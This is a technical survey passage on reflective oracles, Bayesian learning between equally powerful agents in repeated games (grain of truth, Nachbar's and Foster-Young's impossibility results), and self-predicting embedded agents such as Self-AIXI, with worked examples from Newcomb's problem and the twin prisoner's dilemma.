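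Even with a limit, the oracle is powerful. Suppose the question is whether any setting of 100 switches meets a list of conditions. A short program can pick a setting at random and output 1 if it works. If at least one setting works, the program outputs 1 with probability at least 2<sup>−100</sup>. A single query with a threshold of 2<sup>−101</sup> therefore settles the question, even though there are about 10<sup>30</sup> settings. *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* also argues that the oracle can solve problems that need a lot of memory, by passing a half-finished calculation from one query to the next. These results are preliminary. A commenter found the existence proof less than rigorous but expected that it could be repaired.

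Even if the oracle is computable, A can't always compute its answers before the deadline. If a program could compute them within the oracle's time limit, T′ could too, and would contradict the oracle as before. So computing the answers must sometimes take longer than running the programs they are about. An agent with N steps can use an oracle for N-step programs if someone else supplies it, but can't in general compute the answers itself.

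### When agent and predictor have different oracles

In the running example, A and P used the same oracle. Suppose instead that A has an oracle that selects the full box, while P runs its copy of A with another oracle that selects the empty one. Both oracles are reflective. The real A receives the answer 1 and takes one box. The copy receives the answer 0 and takes both, so P leaves the box empty and A gets nothing. If the oracles were exchanged, A would take both boxes, find the closed one full and collect $1,001,000. A's oracle answers correctly when every program uses it, but here P's copy of A uses a different one.

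Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a common oracle critical, but write that it is "hard to see how" it can be justified. They see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to play an equilibrium. For example, someone who has watched an opponent mostly choose "rock" in rock, paper, scissors would naturally choose "paper", not an even mixture of the three. They find it more sensible for a single agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest that a shared oracle may be a reasonable model for members of the same culture, or for the parts of one mind.

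The assumption is easier to defend when the predictor simulates the agent. A real program would have to replace the oracle with code that supplies an answer, perhaps Leike and colleagues' search, stopped at a fixed stage. If that code is deterministic and is part of A's program, P's copy of A contains it too, so both runs get the same answer as long as A finishes within N steps. For the agent that copies the answer, either answer will be true, because "full" makes both runs take one box and "empty" makes both take two.

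A predictor that reasons about A with code of its own gives no such guarantee. Fallenstein and colleagues end their talk on Solomonoff induction by pointing out that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world, so real systems that predict one another will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts.

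## Can universal learners come to predict learners as powerful as themselves?

An agent needs a program's text to ask a reflective oracle about it. An agent without P's text has to learn how P behaves from P's past forecasts, while P may also be learning about the agent. Game theorists model this as an infinitely repeated game in which each player sees the others' past actions. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it after every round, and plays a best response, a strategy with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. Players discount later payoffs, and more patient players discount them less.

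In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that such players learn to predict each other if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use. A grain of truth in each prior, however small, is enough. Their play then comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

The part about prediction follows from the bound on Bayesian learners in the first section. The learner's total loss is at most a fixed number of bits greater than that of someone who knew the opponent's strategy, so large errors must eventually become rare. If the opponent tosses coins, the learner comes to know the probabilities but cannot predict the individual results. It may also remain wrong about how the opponent would have responded to moves that were never made.

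The theorem doesn't provide the priors. Each player plays a best response to its own beliefs, so the class of strategies the players consider possible has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that class. Finding a large class with this property is called the grain of truth problem.

### Classes that are too small or too large

Suppose each player in matching pennies is certain that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. The matcher, who wins if the coins match, will always play heads after estimating a 60% chance that the other player's coin lands heads. Unless their estimate makes both actions equally good, each player chooses an action without tossing a coin, so each is wrong about how the other plays. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) compares this to each player being certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

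The class of all strategies contains every best response, but nobody can learn to predict every strategy in it. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows this with a diagonal argument. For any forecasting method, some strategy always plays "left" when the forecast gives "left" a probability of ½ or less, and always plays "right" otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least ½ in every round.

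The grim trigger strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma form a small class that works. For each round t, the strategy g<sub>t</sub> cooperates until round t, or until someone defects, and defects forever after. The class also includes the strategy that defects only in response to a defection. Once anyone has defected, every member of the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to choose when, if ever, to defect first. Every best response is therefore another grim trigger strategy.

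As before, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Let δ be the present value of a dollar received next round, and let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates both in this round and in the next. Defecting now instead of next round gains $1 immediately and loses $3 × δp on average. Waiting is better if δp is greater than 1/3, so at δ = 0.9, a player who thinks p is above 37% keeps cooperating. Two such players eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever.

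Leike and colleagues point out that the class no longer contains its own best responses if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Against tit-for-tat, a player who has defected can restore cooperation by cooperating once, but a grim trigger strategy never does.

### Why AIXI is outside its own class

A natural large class is the set of all computable strategies. A learner can give every strategy in it positive weight, because programs can be listed, but a learner that does this can't itself be computable.

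No computable learner can give positive weight to every computable sequence of bits. Suppose one did. We could write a program that runs the learner on the bits so far and outputs a next bit to which the learner gives a probability of at most 51%. (We use 51% because a program can compute the learner's probabilities only to limited precision.) The program's output is a computable sequence, so the learner gives it some positive weight, say 2<sup>−100</sup>. The learner must therefore give the first n bits of the sequence a probability of at least 2<sup>−100</sup>, however large n is. But that probability is at most 0.51<sup>n</sup>, which is below 2<sup>−100</sup> once n reaches 103.

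Solomonoff's predictor avoids the contradiction by being uncomputable. Kusum explains that no program can list all and only the computable probability distributions, because some programs fail to produce a next bit and there is no general way to exclude them. Solomonoff therefore included those programs too, which allows a program to approximate the weighted sum of all the hypotheses from below. But a forecast is a ratio of two such sums and is in general only limit-computable, so the predictor isn't one of its own hypotheses.

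AIXI plans with a Bayesian mixture over computable environments. An environment that contains a second AIXI is not among them, because AIXI's actions are uncomputable. Two AIXIs that play matching pennies therefore lack a grain of truth about each other, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply to them. Leike and colleagues note that this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

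This failure is not due to size, since the Solomonoff prior gives weight to programs of every length and AIXI can be defined in a few lines. An ordinary oracle doesn't fix it, for the reason given in the previous section.

### Nachbar's evil twins

Nachbar's impossibility theorem covers many classes at once, including the strategies that remember only the last few rounds and those that ordinary programs can carry out, with or without coin tosses. It concerns four conditions on a class of strategies:

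- **Learnability.** When both players use strategies from the class, each comes to forecast the other's next action accurately in almost all rounds.
- **Consistency.** For every ε above zero, each player has a strategy in the class that is within ε of a best response.
- **Relabelling.** If the class contains a deterministic strategy for one player, it also contains the strategy for the other player that does the same calculation and then translates the resulting action into one of its own by a fixed table.
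- **Purity.** For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the original gives more than some fixed probability.

If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs can satisfy all four conditions in a game where neither player has an action that is best whatever the other does. The same is true however patient the players are if the best payoff a player can guarantee with a single fixed action is lower than the payoff the opponent can hold that player down to. Matching pennies with a $1 stake is an example, because a fixed action guarantees nothing better than a $1 loss, but the opponent can't push a player's average payoff below zero. The theorem doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is best in a single round whatever the other player does.

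For each deterministic strategy s, the proof constructs an "evil twin" that computes s's next action and plays the reply most damaging to s. In matching pennies, the evil twin is again the diagonal program. In a game that pays both players only when their actions differ, it is an exact copy of s, since two identical programs always choose the same action.

The class contains the twin of each of its deterministic strategies, by relabelling. Suppose a player uses such a strategy s against the twin of s. If the player learns to predict the twin, it can see that s loses every round, so s isn't a best response. If the player never learns to predict the twin, the class isn't learnable.

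Purity extends the argument to randomising strategies. If a randomising strategy is nearly optimal, so is any deterministic strategy that takes only actions the original takes fairly often. If the original takes each of those actions with probability above 0.4, and a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now, the deterministic strategy's shortfall is at most 25 times the original's. The evil twin rules out the deterministic strategy, so it also rules out the randomising one.

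Nachbar's theorem is about learning every strategy in the class. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, and that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games.

### Foster and Young's random payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, start with a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. Before play begins, they add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff and tell each player only its own payoffs. The players optimise perfectly and forecast each other from past actions alone. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't approach a Nash equilibrium.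 This result makes no assumption about the players' priors and doesn't require them to be Bayesian.

For players who care only about the current round, the reason is simple. Suppose the matcher gets $1.03 for matching on heads, $1 for matching on tails, and nothing otherwise. It randomises only if the two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs, which requires a forecast p for heads that satisfies

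1.03p = 1 − p, so p = 100/203, or about 49.26%.

After ten rounds there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, possible histories, so the player's forecasting rule can have produced at most that many different forecasts. The payoffs could have been any of a continuum of numbers, so the probability that one of these forecasts makes the player exactly indifferent between its actions, as it must be to randomise, is zero. The same is true in every later round, so neither player ever randomises. But if both play definite actions and both forecast well, the player about to lose would foresee it and switch, so at least one of them must be forecasting badly.

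Patient players are harder to analyse, because they might follow predictable patterns of threats and rewards. Foster and Young prove that good forecasts would eventually force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, and that such randomising also requires exact coincidences among the payoffs.

The players may still look predictable to an outside observer. If each best-responds to the other's past frequencies, the overall proportions of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, while the players' forecasts for the next round stay poor. The result also depends on perfect optimisation, since a player willing to lose a fraction of a cent could randomise whenever its forecast was near 49.26%.

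### A learner that belongs to its own class

Leike and colleagues proposed the first general solution in 2016. Their class consists of every strategy that a probabilistic Turing machine can carry out with access to one shared reflective oracle O. It contains all computable strategies. It also contains the best response to any belief that a program can compute with O, because the program can query O to find which of two actions has the higher expected payoff, as the causal decision theorist did in the previous section.

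The learner's mixture of all these strategies must also be in the class. The 2016 paper didn't construct this mixture or fully prove that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold, but Wyeth and colleagues did both.

Let w<sub>π</sub> be the weight of strategy π, and let π(h) be the probability it gives to its own actions in a history h. The obvious forecast for the next action a is the weighted sum of π(ha) over all strategies, divided by the weighted sum of π(h). But with Solomonoff's weights, a program can only approximate these sums from below. The ratio rises with the estimate of the numerator and falls as the estimate of the denominator rises, so an early estimate of the ratio may be too high or too low.

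Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that obtains its own text by the recursion theorem:

```
Q:  on history h, ask O for the probability, ζ(h), that Q itself gives to h
    approximate, from below, (weighted sum of π(ha)) / ζ(h) for each action a
    output a with that probability
```

Here ζ is Q after the oracle has filled in any missing probability. Q finds ζ(h) by binary search and never runs itself, so there is no regress. The denominator is now a number that Q can compute to any precision, and the ratio can be approximated from below, which is enough for Q to sample an action. Multiplying ζ(h) by the forecast for a cancels the denominator:

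ζ(ha) ≥ ζ(h) × (weighted sum of π(ha)) / ζ(h) ≥ w<sub>π</sub> × π(ha) for every π.

So ζ assigns every history at least w<sub>π</sub> times the probability that π assigns it. It therefore satisfies the usual guarantee for a Bayesian learner, and it belongs to the class.

Suppose the class held only "always heads", with weight ½, and a fair coin, with weight ¼. In the first round, Q outputs heads with probability ½ + ⅛ = ⅝ and tails with probability ⅛. The oracle divides the missing ¼ between them. If the oracle gives it all to tails, ζ's probability of heads is ⅝, and its probability of a second head after the first is (9/16) ÷ (5/8) = 90%. If the oracle gives it all to heads, ζ's probability of heads is ⅞, and Q's own probability of a second head after the first is (9/16) ÷ (7/8), or about 64%. In both cases the probability of two heads in a row is at least 9/16, as the weights require.

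| Class of strategies | Can a learner predict every member? | Does it contain the best responses? |
|---|---|---|
| Coins with a fixed bias | yes | no |
| Grim triggers | yes | yes, in the prisoner's dilemma |
| All computable strategies | yes, if the learner is uncomputable | not in Nachbar's games |
| All strategies | no | yes |
| Computable with a shared reflective oracle | yes | yes |

### Matching pennies between two universal learners

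Wyeth and colleagues prove that the players in a known, computable repeated game converge in Kalai and Lehrer's sense if each uses ζ as its belief about every other player and plays a best response from the class. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up playing heads about half the time.

A forecast can persist only if it leaves both players indifferent. Suppose the matcher keeps forecasting a 60% chance of heads. It plays heads every time, and the other player learns this and plays tails every time. On each tail, the matcher loses log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.4), about 1.32 bits, relative to a hypothesis that predicted tails. If the other player's strategy has a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, this can happen at most 75 times. If both players are indifferent, the oracle may answer either way when a player asks which action is better, and its random answers make the players'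 actions random.

A strategy that plays against ζ's forecasts shows how exact these ties must be. It queries O on whether ζ gives heads a probability above ½, then plays tails if the answer is 1 and heads if it is 0. This strategy is in the class too, so ζ has to learn it. If its weight is 2<sup>−100</sup>, a standard inequality implies that the squared errors of ζ's forecasts over the whole future add up to at most 100 × (ln 2)/2, or about 34.7, on average. Whenever the forecast for heads isn't exactly ½, the strategy is certain to play the side to which ζ gives the lower probability, which adds more than ¼ to that sum. There are therefore fewer than 139 such rounds on average. In all the others, the forecast is exactly ½ and the oracle randomises.

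### Where the impossibility results stop applying

The new class satisfies three of Nachbar's conditions and violates purity. Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a strategy that works through a list of all programs. In round t, it queries O on whether the t-th program is more likely than not to play heads after the current history, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, and if it is program number 500, the listing strategy contradicts it for certain in round 500. So no deterministic strategy in the class can confine itself to actions that the listing strategy might take. The evil-twin argument needs a deterministic strategy that can, so it does not work for this class.

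Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the payoffs in this setting must be computable. There are only countably many computable numbers, so a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution is uncomputable with probability 1. The theorem can therefore exclude computable payoffs, which are exactly the cases the new result covers.

Wyeth and colleagues add that the argument would fail in their setting anyway. Foster and Young fix the forecasting rules before they draw the payoffs, so a forecast could equal 100/203 only by chance. But ζ mixes over all programs, including those that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle fills in their missing probabilities. This leaves enough freedom for a forecast to land exactly on the point of indifference.

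### Players who don't know the game

The results so far assume that the players know the rules. In an unknown game, a Bayesian learner can fail even with a grain of truth. If its prior makes a safe action look dangerous enough, the learner never tries that action and so never finds out that it is safe.

Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. It follows each hypothesis for long enough that only a small fraction of the total discounted value lies beyond that period. With a fraction of 1% and a discount factor of 0.99, the period is 459 steps. The fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so the periods keep getting longer.

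In any computable game, if every player does this, the probability that each is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players needn't know at first that anyone else exists, because each one's hypotheses are whole environments that may contain other players. These strategies are limit-computable because some reflective oracle is. Wyeth and colleagues prove this for priors whose weights sum to 1 and can be computed to any precision.

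The guarantee applies from whatever situation the agent has reached. Suppose a predictor offers Newcomb's problem every day but leaves for good if anyone takes both boxes. An agent that takes both boxes once, as an experiment, gets nothing afterwards. Every strategy is then equally good, so the agent counts as optimal.

A best responder can also choose badly against P. Suppose P is the second player in a known repeated game and, in every round, runs a deterministic A on the history so far. If A can use O, so can P, and P's strategy is in the class. A can therefore learn to predict correctly what is in the box. But a best response treats P's strategy as fixed, even though that strategy contains A's program. If A cares only about the current round, it takes both boxes whatever it believes, so it earns $1,000 a round while correctly predicting that the box will be empty.

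### Learning a rule about half the data

A learner may also face a process that is outside its class but partly follows a rule. For example, we can write a series of Newcomb games as a string of bits, with each choice (1 for one box) followed by the contents of the closed box (1 for full). If P is always right, every second bit repeats the one before it, even if the choices themselves follow no computable pattern.

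Kusum uses this kind of sequence to show what reflective oracles add to Solomonoff's predictor. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the ordinary predictor can fail to learn the rule. They chose the odd bits using the predictor's own forecasts, so that it infinitely often gave a repeated bit a probability well below 1.

Kusum proves that the version with a reflective oracle, written ξ, can't fail in this way. A computable rule can give a lower and an upper bound for the probability of the next bit after each history, using 0 and 1 where it imposes no constraint. If the true process's probabilities stay within such a rule's bounds, ξ's forecasts converge to the permitted range with probability 1, even if the process isn't computable.

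The proof compares ξ with a hypothesis that copies ξ's forecasts but moves any that fall outside the range to the nearest permitted value. A program with access to O can compute this hypothesis from ξ's forecasts, so it is in the class and has positive weight. If ξ gives a repeated bit only 80%, the corrected hypothesis gives it 100% and gains log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, each time. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, counting the constants in the theorem, this can happen about 310 times. For any rule of this length, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor has no such guarantee because hypotheses built from its own forecasts may lie outside its class.

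ξ is also calibrated on every sequence, including one chosen to defy it. Suppose an opponent outside the class always produces a 0 when ξ gives 1 more than ½, and a 1 otherwise. If ξ kept giving forecasts between 60% and 90%, about that proportion of the following bits would have to be 1, but all of them would be 0. So such forecasts must die out, and ξ's forecasts gather around ½.

Kusum also constructs a predictor exactly as powerful as its class, meaning that a hypothesis is in the class if and only if a program can compute it from the predictor's forecasts. The predictor stores the other hypotheses' probabilities in the forecasts it makes after histories of zero or more 1s followed by a single 0. Every sequence starts with at most one such history, so storing the probabilities changes at most one forecast along it and reduces the probability the predictor gives the sequence by at most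 a factor of three.

### What a bounded agent can take from this

These theorems show that two equally powerful learners can predict each other. Neither has to be larger or run longer than the other, and neither is necessarily able to defy the other's forecasts indefinitely.

With an oracle, learning about an equal could even be fairly quick. A universal learner's program is short because it only has to specify how to list all the other programs and weigh them. If it takes 5,000 bits, the learner's excess loss against an opponent of the same kind is at most about 5,000 bits. Against an opponent with an arbitrary million-bit program, the excess loss could reach a million bits, which is as much as a learner would lose by giving even odds on each of a million predictable moves.

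Without an oracle, the bound on ζ's total loss would no longer apply. A bounded agent would have to stop the search for the oracle's answers at some stage, without knowing how many of them would later change, and those errors would carry over into its forecasts. The exact ties that let ζ learn its own defier would probably disappear as well, since nothing would make a program's rounded forecasts equal exactly 100/203. Two agents that stopped at different stages could also be using different oracles, while the convergence theorems assume that all players share one.

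## What changes when an agent must also predict its own actions?

AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them. An agent facing a predictor that simulates it can't easily avoid predicting its own actions, because forecasting what the predictor will do partly means forecasting what the agent itself will do. But some philosophers think a deliberating agent can't sensibly assign probabilities to its own options.

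Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". One of their arguments assumes that a probability is a willingness to bet. Suppose tea is worth 20 cents more to a woman than coffee, and a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays $1 if she drinks coffee. She should buy the bet at any price below 80 cents and then drink coffee. If it pays 10 cents, she should pay nothing for it and drink tea. Her betting rate, the most she should pay as a share of the payout, falls from 80% to zero without any change in her opinions, so it can't measure how likely she thinks she is to drink coffee.

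Levi also argued that self-prediction would make the rules of rational choice empty. An agent who is certain she will choose rationally gives every bad option a probability of zero. But an option she is certain not to take isn't open to her, so the rules have nothing left to exclude. Another argument is that such probabilities would be useless, because an agent chooses by comparing the options' consequences, not how likely she is to take them.

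*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Wlodek Rabinowicz, 2002) and *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Alan Hájek, 2016) both reject the thesis. The betting argument shows that bets are a poor measure of belief when the bettor controls the result, but the bettor may still have a belief. Levi's argument about rationality applies only if the agent is certain what she will do, and someone who is 95% sure she will drink tea can still choose coffee. The argument from uselessness applies at most to the present choice, because someone deciding whether to join a gym needs to predict how often she will go.

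Evidential decision theory needs the probability of the present choice too, at least in principle, because it uses conditional probabilities such as

Pr(full | one box) = Pr(full and one box) / Pr(one box).

If the agent is certain that it won't take one box, this is zero divided by zero.

### The five-and-ten problem

Certainty about one's own action causes a similar problem for proof-based agents. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill:

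```
A:  search, up to some length, for proofs of statements of the form
        "if A outputs 'five', the payoff is x, and if A outputs 'ten', the payoff is y"
    on finding one in which x is greater than y, output "five"
    otherwise, output "ten"
```

The agent A knows its own program and knows that it will get whichever bill it takes, $5 or $10, so it should take the $10. Let φ be the statement "if A outputs 'five', the payoff is $5, and if A outputs 'ten', the payoff is $0".

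1. Suppose φ has a proof within the limit. A finds it and outputs "five".
2. The payoff is then $5, so the first half of φ is true. The second half is true as well, because A doesn't output "ten".
3. So if φ has a proof, φ is true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, φ does have a proof. If A's limit is large enough, A finds it and takes the $5.

Everything A proves is true, but the claim about "ten" is true only because A doesn't output "ten". One repair is to make A output "ten" whenever it proves that it won't. Step 1 then fails, because a proof of φ leads to "five" only if A has found no proof that it avoids "ten". Proof systems have trouble proving that their own searches will find no such proof.

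An agent that uses probabilities can make a similar mistake without being certain. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to taking the $10, and almost all of that comes from cases where its hardware has broken. When it considers taking the $10, it concludes that its hardware must be broken and expects a poor result. It therefore takes the $5, which leaves the belief untested.

### Replacing planning with a self-model

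Planning many steps ahead takes a lot of computation. With ten actions and ten possible percepts (an observation together with a reward) at each step, an agent that looks five steps ahead has 10<sup>10</sup> sequences to consider. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Hutter and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs less computation. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has one Bayesian mixture over environments and another over policies, and it uses the second as a model of itself. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts.

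Self-AIXI can still come to act as if it planned far ahead. At first, it improves by one step on whatever its self-model predicts. As the self-model learns to predict these improved choices, the next improvement builds on them, which amounts to planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under two assumptions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. They gave no class for which this is true.

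Wyeth and colleagues showed that their class of strategies that use a shared reflective oracle meets this condition. The class contains both the self-model and the policy that picks the action with the highest value under the self-model.

The other assumption is about actions that the agent avoids. Wyeth (2025) illustrates it in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* with an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth $100, staying put $60 and drowning nothing. A planner jumps in, because it will choose to swim. Self-AIXI jumps only if its self-model gives swimming a probability above 60%. If that probability is 50%, the agent stays on the island and never finds out what it would have done in the water.

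Catt and colleagues assumed, roughly, that the self-model is not much worse at predicting good behaviour after actions the agent avoids than after those it takes. They conjectured that this is true for all reasonable classes of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture. For some choice of programming language in the Solomonoff prior, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never converges to the policy that is best according to its own beliefs about the environment, even though its hypotheses include the truth. The same is true of agents that look any fixed number of steps ahead before relying on the self-model.

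The result on the island also depends on whether the agent treats jumping as evidence about itself. Suppose its self-model contains three policies:

| Policy | Chance of jumping each day | In the water | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10% | swims | 30% |
| Reckless | 10% | sinks | 10% |
| Timid | 0% | sinks | 60% |

If the agent keeps these weights when it considers jumping, the chance of swimming is 30%, so jumping is worth $30 and the agent stays. If it first updates on the jump, it rules out the timid policy, which raises the chance of swimming to 75%. Jumping is then worth $75, so the agent jumps. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one equation in the Self-AIXI paper omits this update, probably by mistake, and that without it Self-AIXI would be a kind of one-step causal decision theorist.

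Updating helps only if the weights are favourable. If the bold policy had a weight of 10% and the reckless one 30%, the chance of swimming after a jump would be 25%, and the agent would stay on the island. Each day it stayed, updating would multiply both weights by 0.9 before rescaling, so their ratio would never change from one to three.

### One prior over universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so its own action gives it no information about a copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a single prior over universes, each of which is a probability distribution over the whole sequence of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent updates the weights of these universes after each of its actions as well as each percept.

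The resulting mixture, ρ, gives both the probability ρ(a | h) that the agent takes action a after history h and the probability ρ(e | h, a) that percept e follows. To evaluate an action, the agent updates ρ as if it had already seen itself take that action. The action can change the agent's forecast through its effects within each universe and by providing evidence about which universe the agent is in.

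A full planner uses only ρ(e | h, a) to choose, so the probabilities it assigns to its own actions, ρ(a | h), play no direct part in the choice, as Spohn and Levi would recommend. Those probabilities still become accurate if ρ gives positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent. Versions that need less computation plan only k steps ahead and use ρ(a | h) to predict their actions after that.

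If the prior treated the agent's policy and its environment as independent, this agent would behave exactly like one with separate beliefs. The paper proves that the Solomonoff prior never treats them as independent, whichever programming language defines it, because it gives more weight to universes in which the two share code.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. With the paper's payoffs in dollars, a player who defects gains $1 and a player who cooperates gives the other $2, so both get $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect.

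Suppose the agent isn't sure that its opponent is a copy. Let s be the probability that it is, and let c be the probability that any other opponent cooperates.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the opponent cooperates | s + (1 − s)c | (1 − s)c |
| Expected payoff | $2s + $2(1 − s)c | $1 + $2(1 − s)c |

By the evidential calculation, cooperating is better if s is greater than 1/2. A causal agent updates its beliefs on percepts but not on the action it is considering, so it uses the same probability q that the opponent cooperates for both actions. It expects $2q from cooperating and $1 + $2q from defecting, so it defects even if it is certain that the opponent is a copy.

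The same calculation applies to Newcomb's problem if s is the probability that P runs the agent's program, and the contents of the box don't depend on the choice when P doesn't run it. An evidential agent then takes one box if s is greater than 1/1000. The threshold is almost the same in Neal's causal argument, where s was the probability that the agent is the simulated run.

Two copies can also learn from repeated play that they are identical. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers a repeated game between two agents that care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having an identical policy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. The agents are in fact identical and break ties in the same way, so their actions always match, and each match is evidence that they are copies.

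Let m<sub>k</sub> be the prior probability that a random policy defects in k consecutive rounds against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the opponent is a copy is

s = α / (α + (1 − α)m<sub>k</sub>).

Suppose 5% of policies always defect. Half of the rest first cooperate in round one, half of the remainder in round two, and so on, so m<sub>k</sub> = 0.05 + 0.95 × 2<sup>−k</sup>. At α = 10%, s is about 40% after three rounds and 50.4% after four, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were 4%, s would never rise above about 45%, and they would defect forever. The paper argues that α would be large because the Solomonoff prior favors shared code.

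### Is the action evidence or an intervention?

The paper argues that causal evaluation suits an agent that is separate from the system it acts on. An embedded agent's choice is one of the events in its universe, so ignoring what the choice reveals means discarding evidence. The paper presents using this evidence as an alternative to logical counterfactuals, since an agent that is unsure which program it is can consider what each action would suggest about its identity.

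A causal decision theorist can answer that an agent should care about what its action causes, and that an action can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. In a standard example, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of having the gene, so a simple evidential agent abstains, even though abstaining doesn't protect it from cancer. A common reply is that the agent can already feel the desire, so its choice reveals nothing more about the gene. This reply works only if the agent can observe whatever links the gene to its choice.

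A causal agent may also cooperate with its copy if it has a false hypothesis. In another of the paper's examples, the agent gives probability α to an environment that copies its action. It comes to cooperate under essentially the same condition as the evidential agent, but because it wrongly thinks that its own cooperation causes the other's. Once an agent must learn how its environment works, its behaviour alone may not show which decision theory it follows.

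### An oracle for the agent's own forecasts

An agent can give positive weight to its own universe only if its hypotheses include programs that use ρ. An ordinary Solomonoff mixture over actions and percepts doesn't include such programs, because the agent that plans with it is uncomputable. Reflective oracles solve this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs a second solution, the reflective universal inductor.

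This inductor is the mixture ρ, together with an oracle that answers only whether the probability ρ gives to bit b after history h is greater than p. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only if that probability equals p. The programs in the mixture can consult this same oracle, so ρ has to be consistent with its own effects on them. The paper proves that such a ρ exists for every suitable prior, but doesn't establish that it is unique.

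The existence proof requires each program to fix a maximum number of queries before each bit it outputs. An agent can therefore estimate a probability to any chosen precision, but it can't compute exact values that need infinitely many queries. The paper's agents look further ahead and tolerate smaller errors as time passes. This brings them close to full planning without assuming anything about the self-model's predictions after actions they avoid. But they must all share one prior, whereas a reflective oracle allows different priors.

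### What the agents converge to

The paper calls the result of this learning a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own mixture, and each mixture gives the right probabilities to everything that actually happens. Full planners with a reflective oracle and approximate planners with the new oracle both get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. The general definition also allows for private information, because each agent may see different things.

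Mutual cooperation between twins is an example. Suppose each twin gives probability 1 − ε to "both cooperate" and ε to "both defect". It expects $2 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so it cooperates. As ε shrinks to zero, the prediction becomes exactly right, while the expected payoff from defecting stays at $1. Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium here, because that is defined by holding the other player's action fixed when one player switches.

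The agents' beliefs about actions they never take don't have to be right. The paper proves that, when agents must learn what rewards their actions bring, every combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent that always takes the $5 is in equilibrium if it believes that the $10 bill would be worthless. An agent that always takes both boxes from P correctly predicts its $1,000 every time, and it is also in equilibrium if it believes that taking one box would reveal a universe in which it gets nothing.

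The paper also defines a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents use one common distribution to evaluate actions that nobody takes. In repeated games with known payoffs, agents that share the same mixture converge to playing as they would in an approximate equilibrium of this kind. The common distribution makes their beliefs about untried actions agree, but those beliefs could still be wrong.

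### An agent that doesn't assume it controls its future

Wyeth independently proposed a similar agent that uses a reflective-oracle version of the Solomonoff prior over the joint sequence of actions and percepts. The agent evaluates only its next action evidentially and relies on self-prediction for everything after that.

His reason for not planning further is that an embedded agent may lose control of itself. For example, radiation in some rooms of a nuclear site might flip bits in a cleanup robot's memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, because each time it plans to behave properly once inside. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. But the same self-doubt can also keep the agent on its island when it could have swum.

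Wyeth also compares his single mixture with Self-AIXI's two mixtures. If all of them use the same reflective oracle, the probabilities they give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. He concludes that the choice between them is only an inductive bias, since Self-AIXI can learn that it is embedded and his agent can learn that it isn't. A constant factor limits the total disagreement over a long history, but it hardly restricts a single forecast. If the factor were 2<sup>100</sup>, the two agents could disagree almost completely about what a twin would do in a one-round game.

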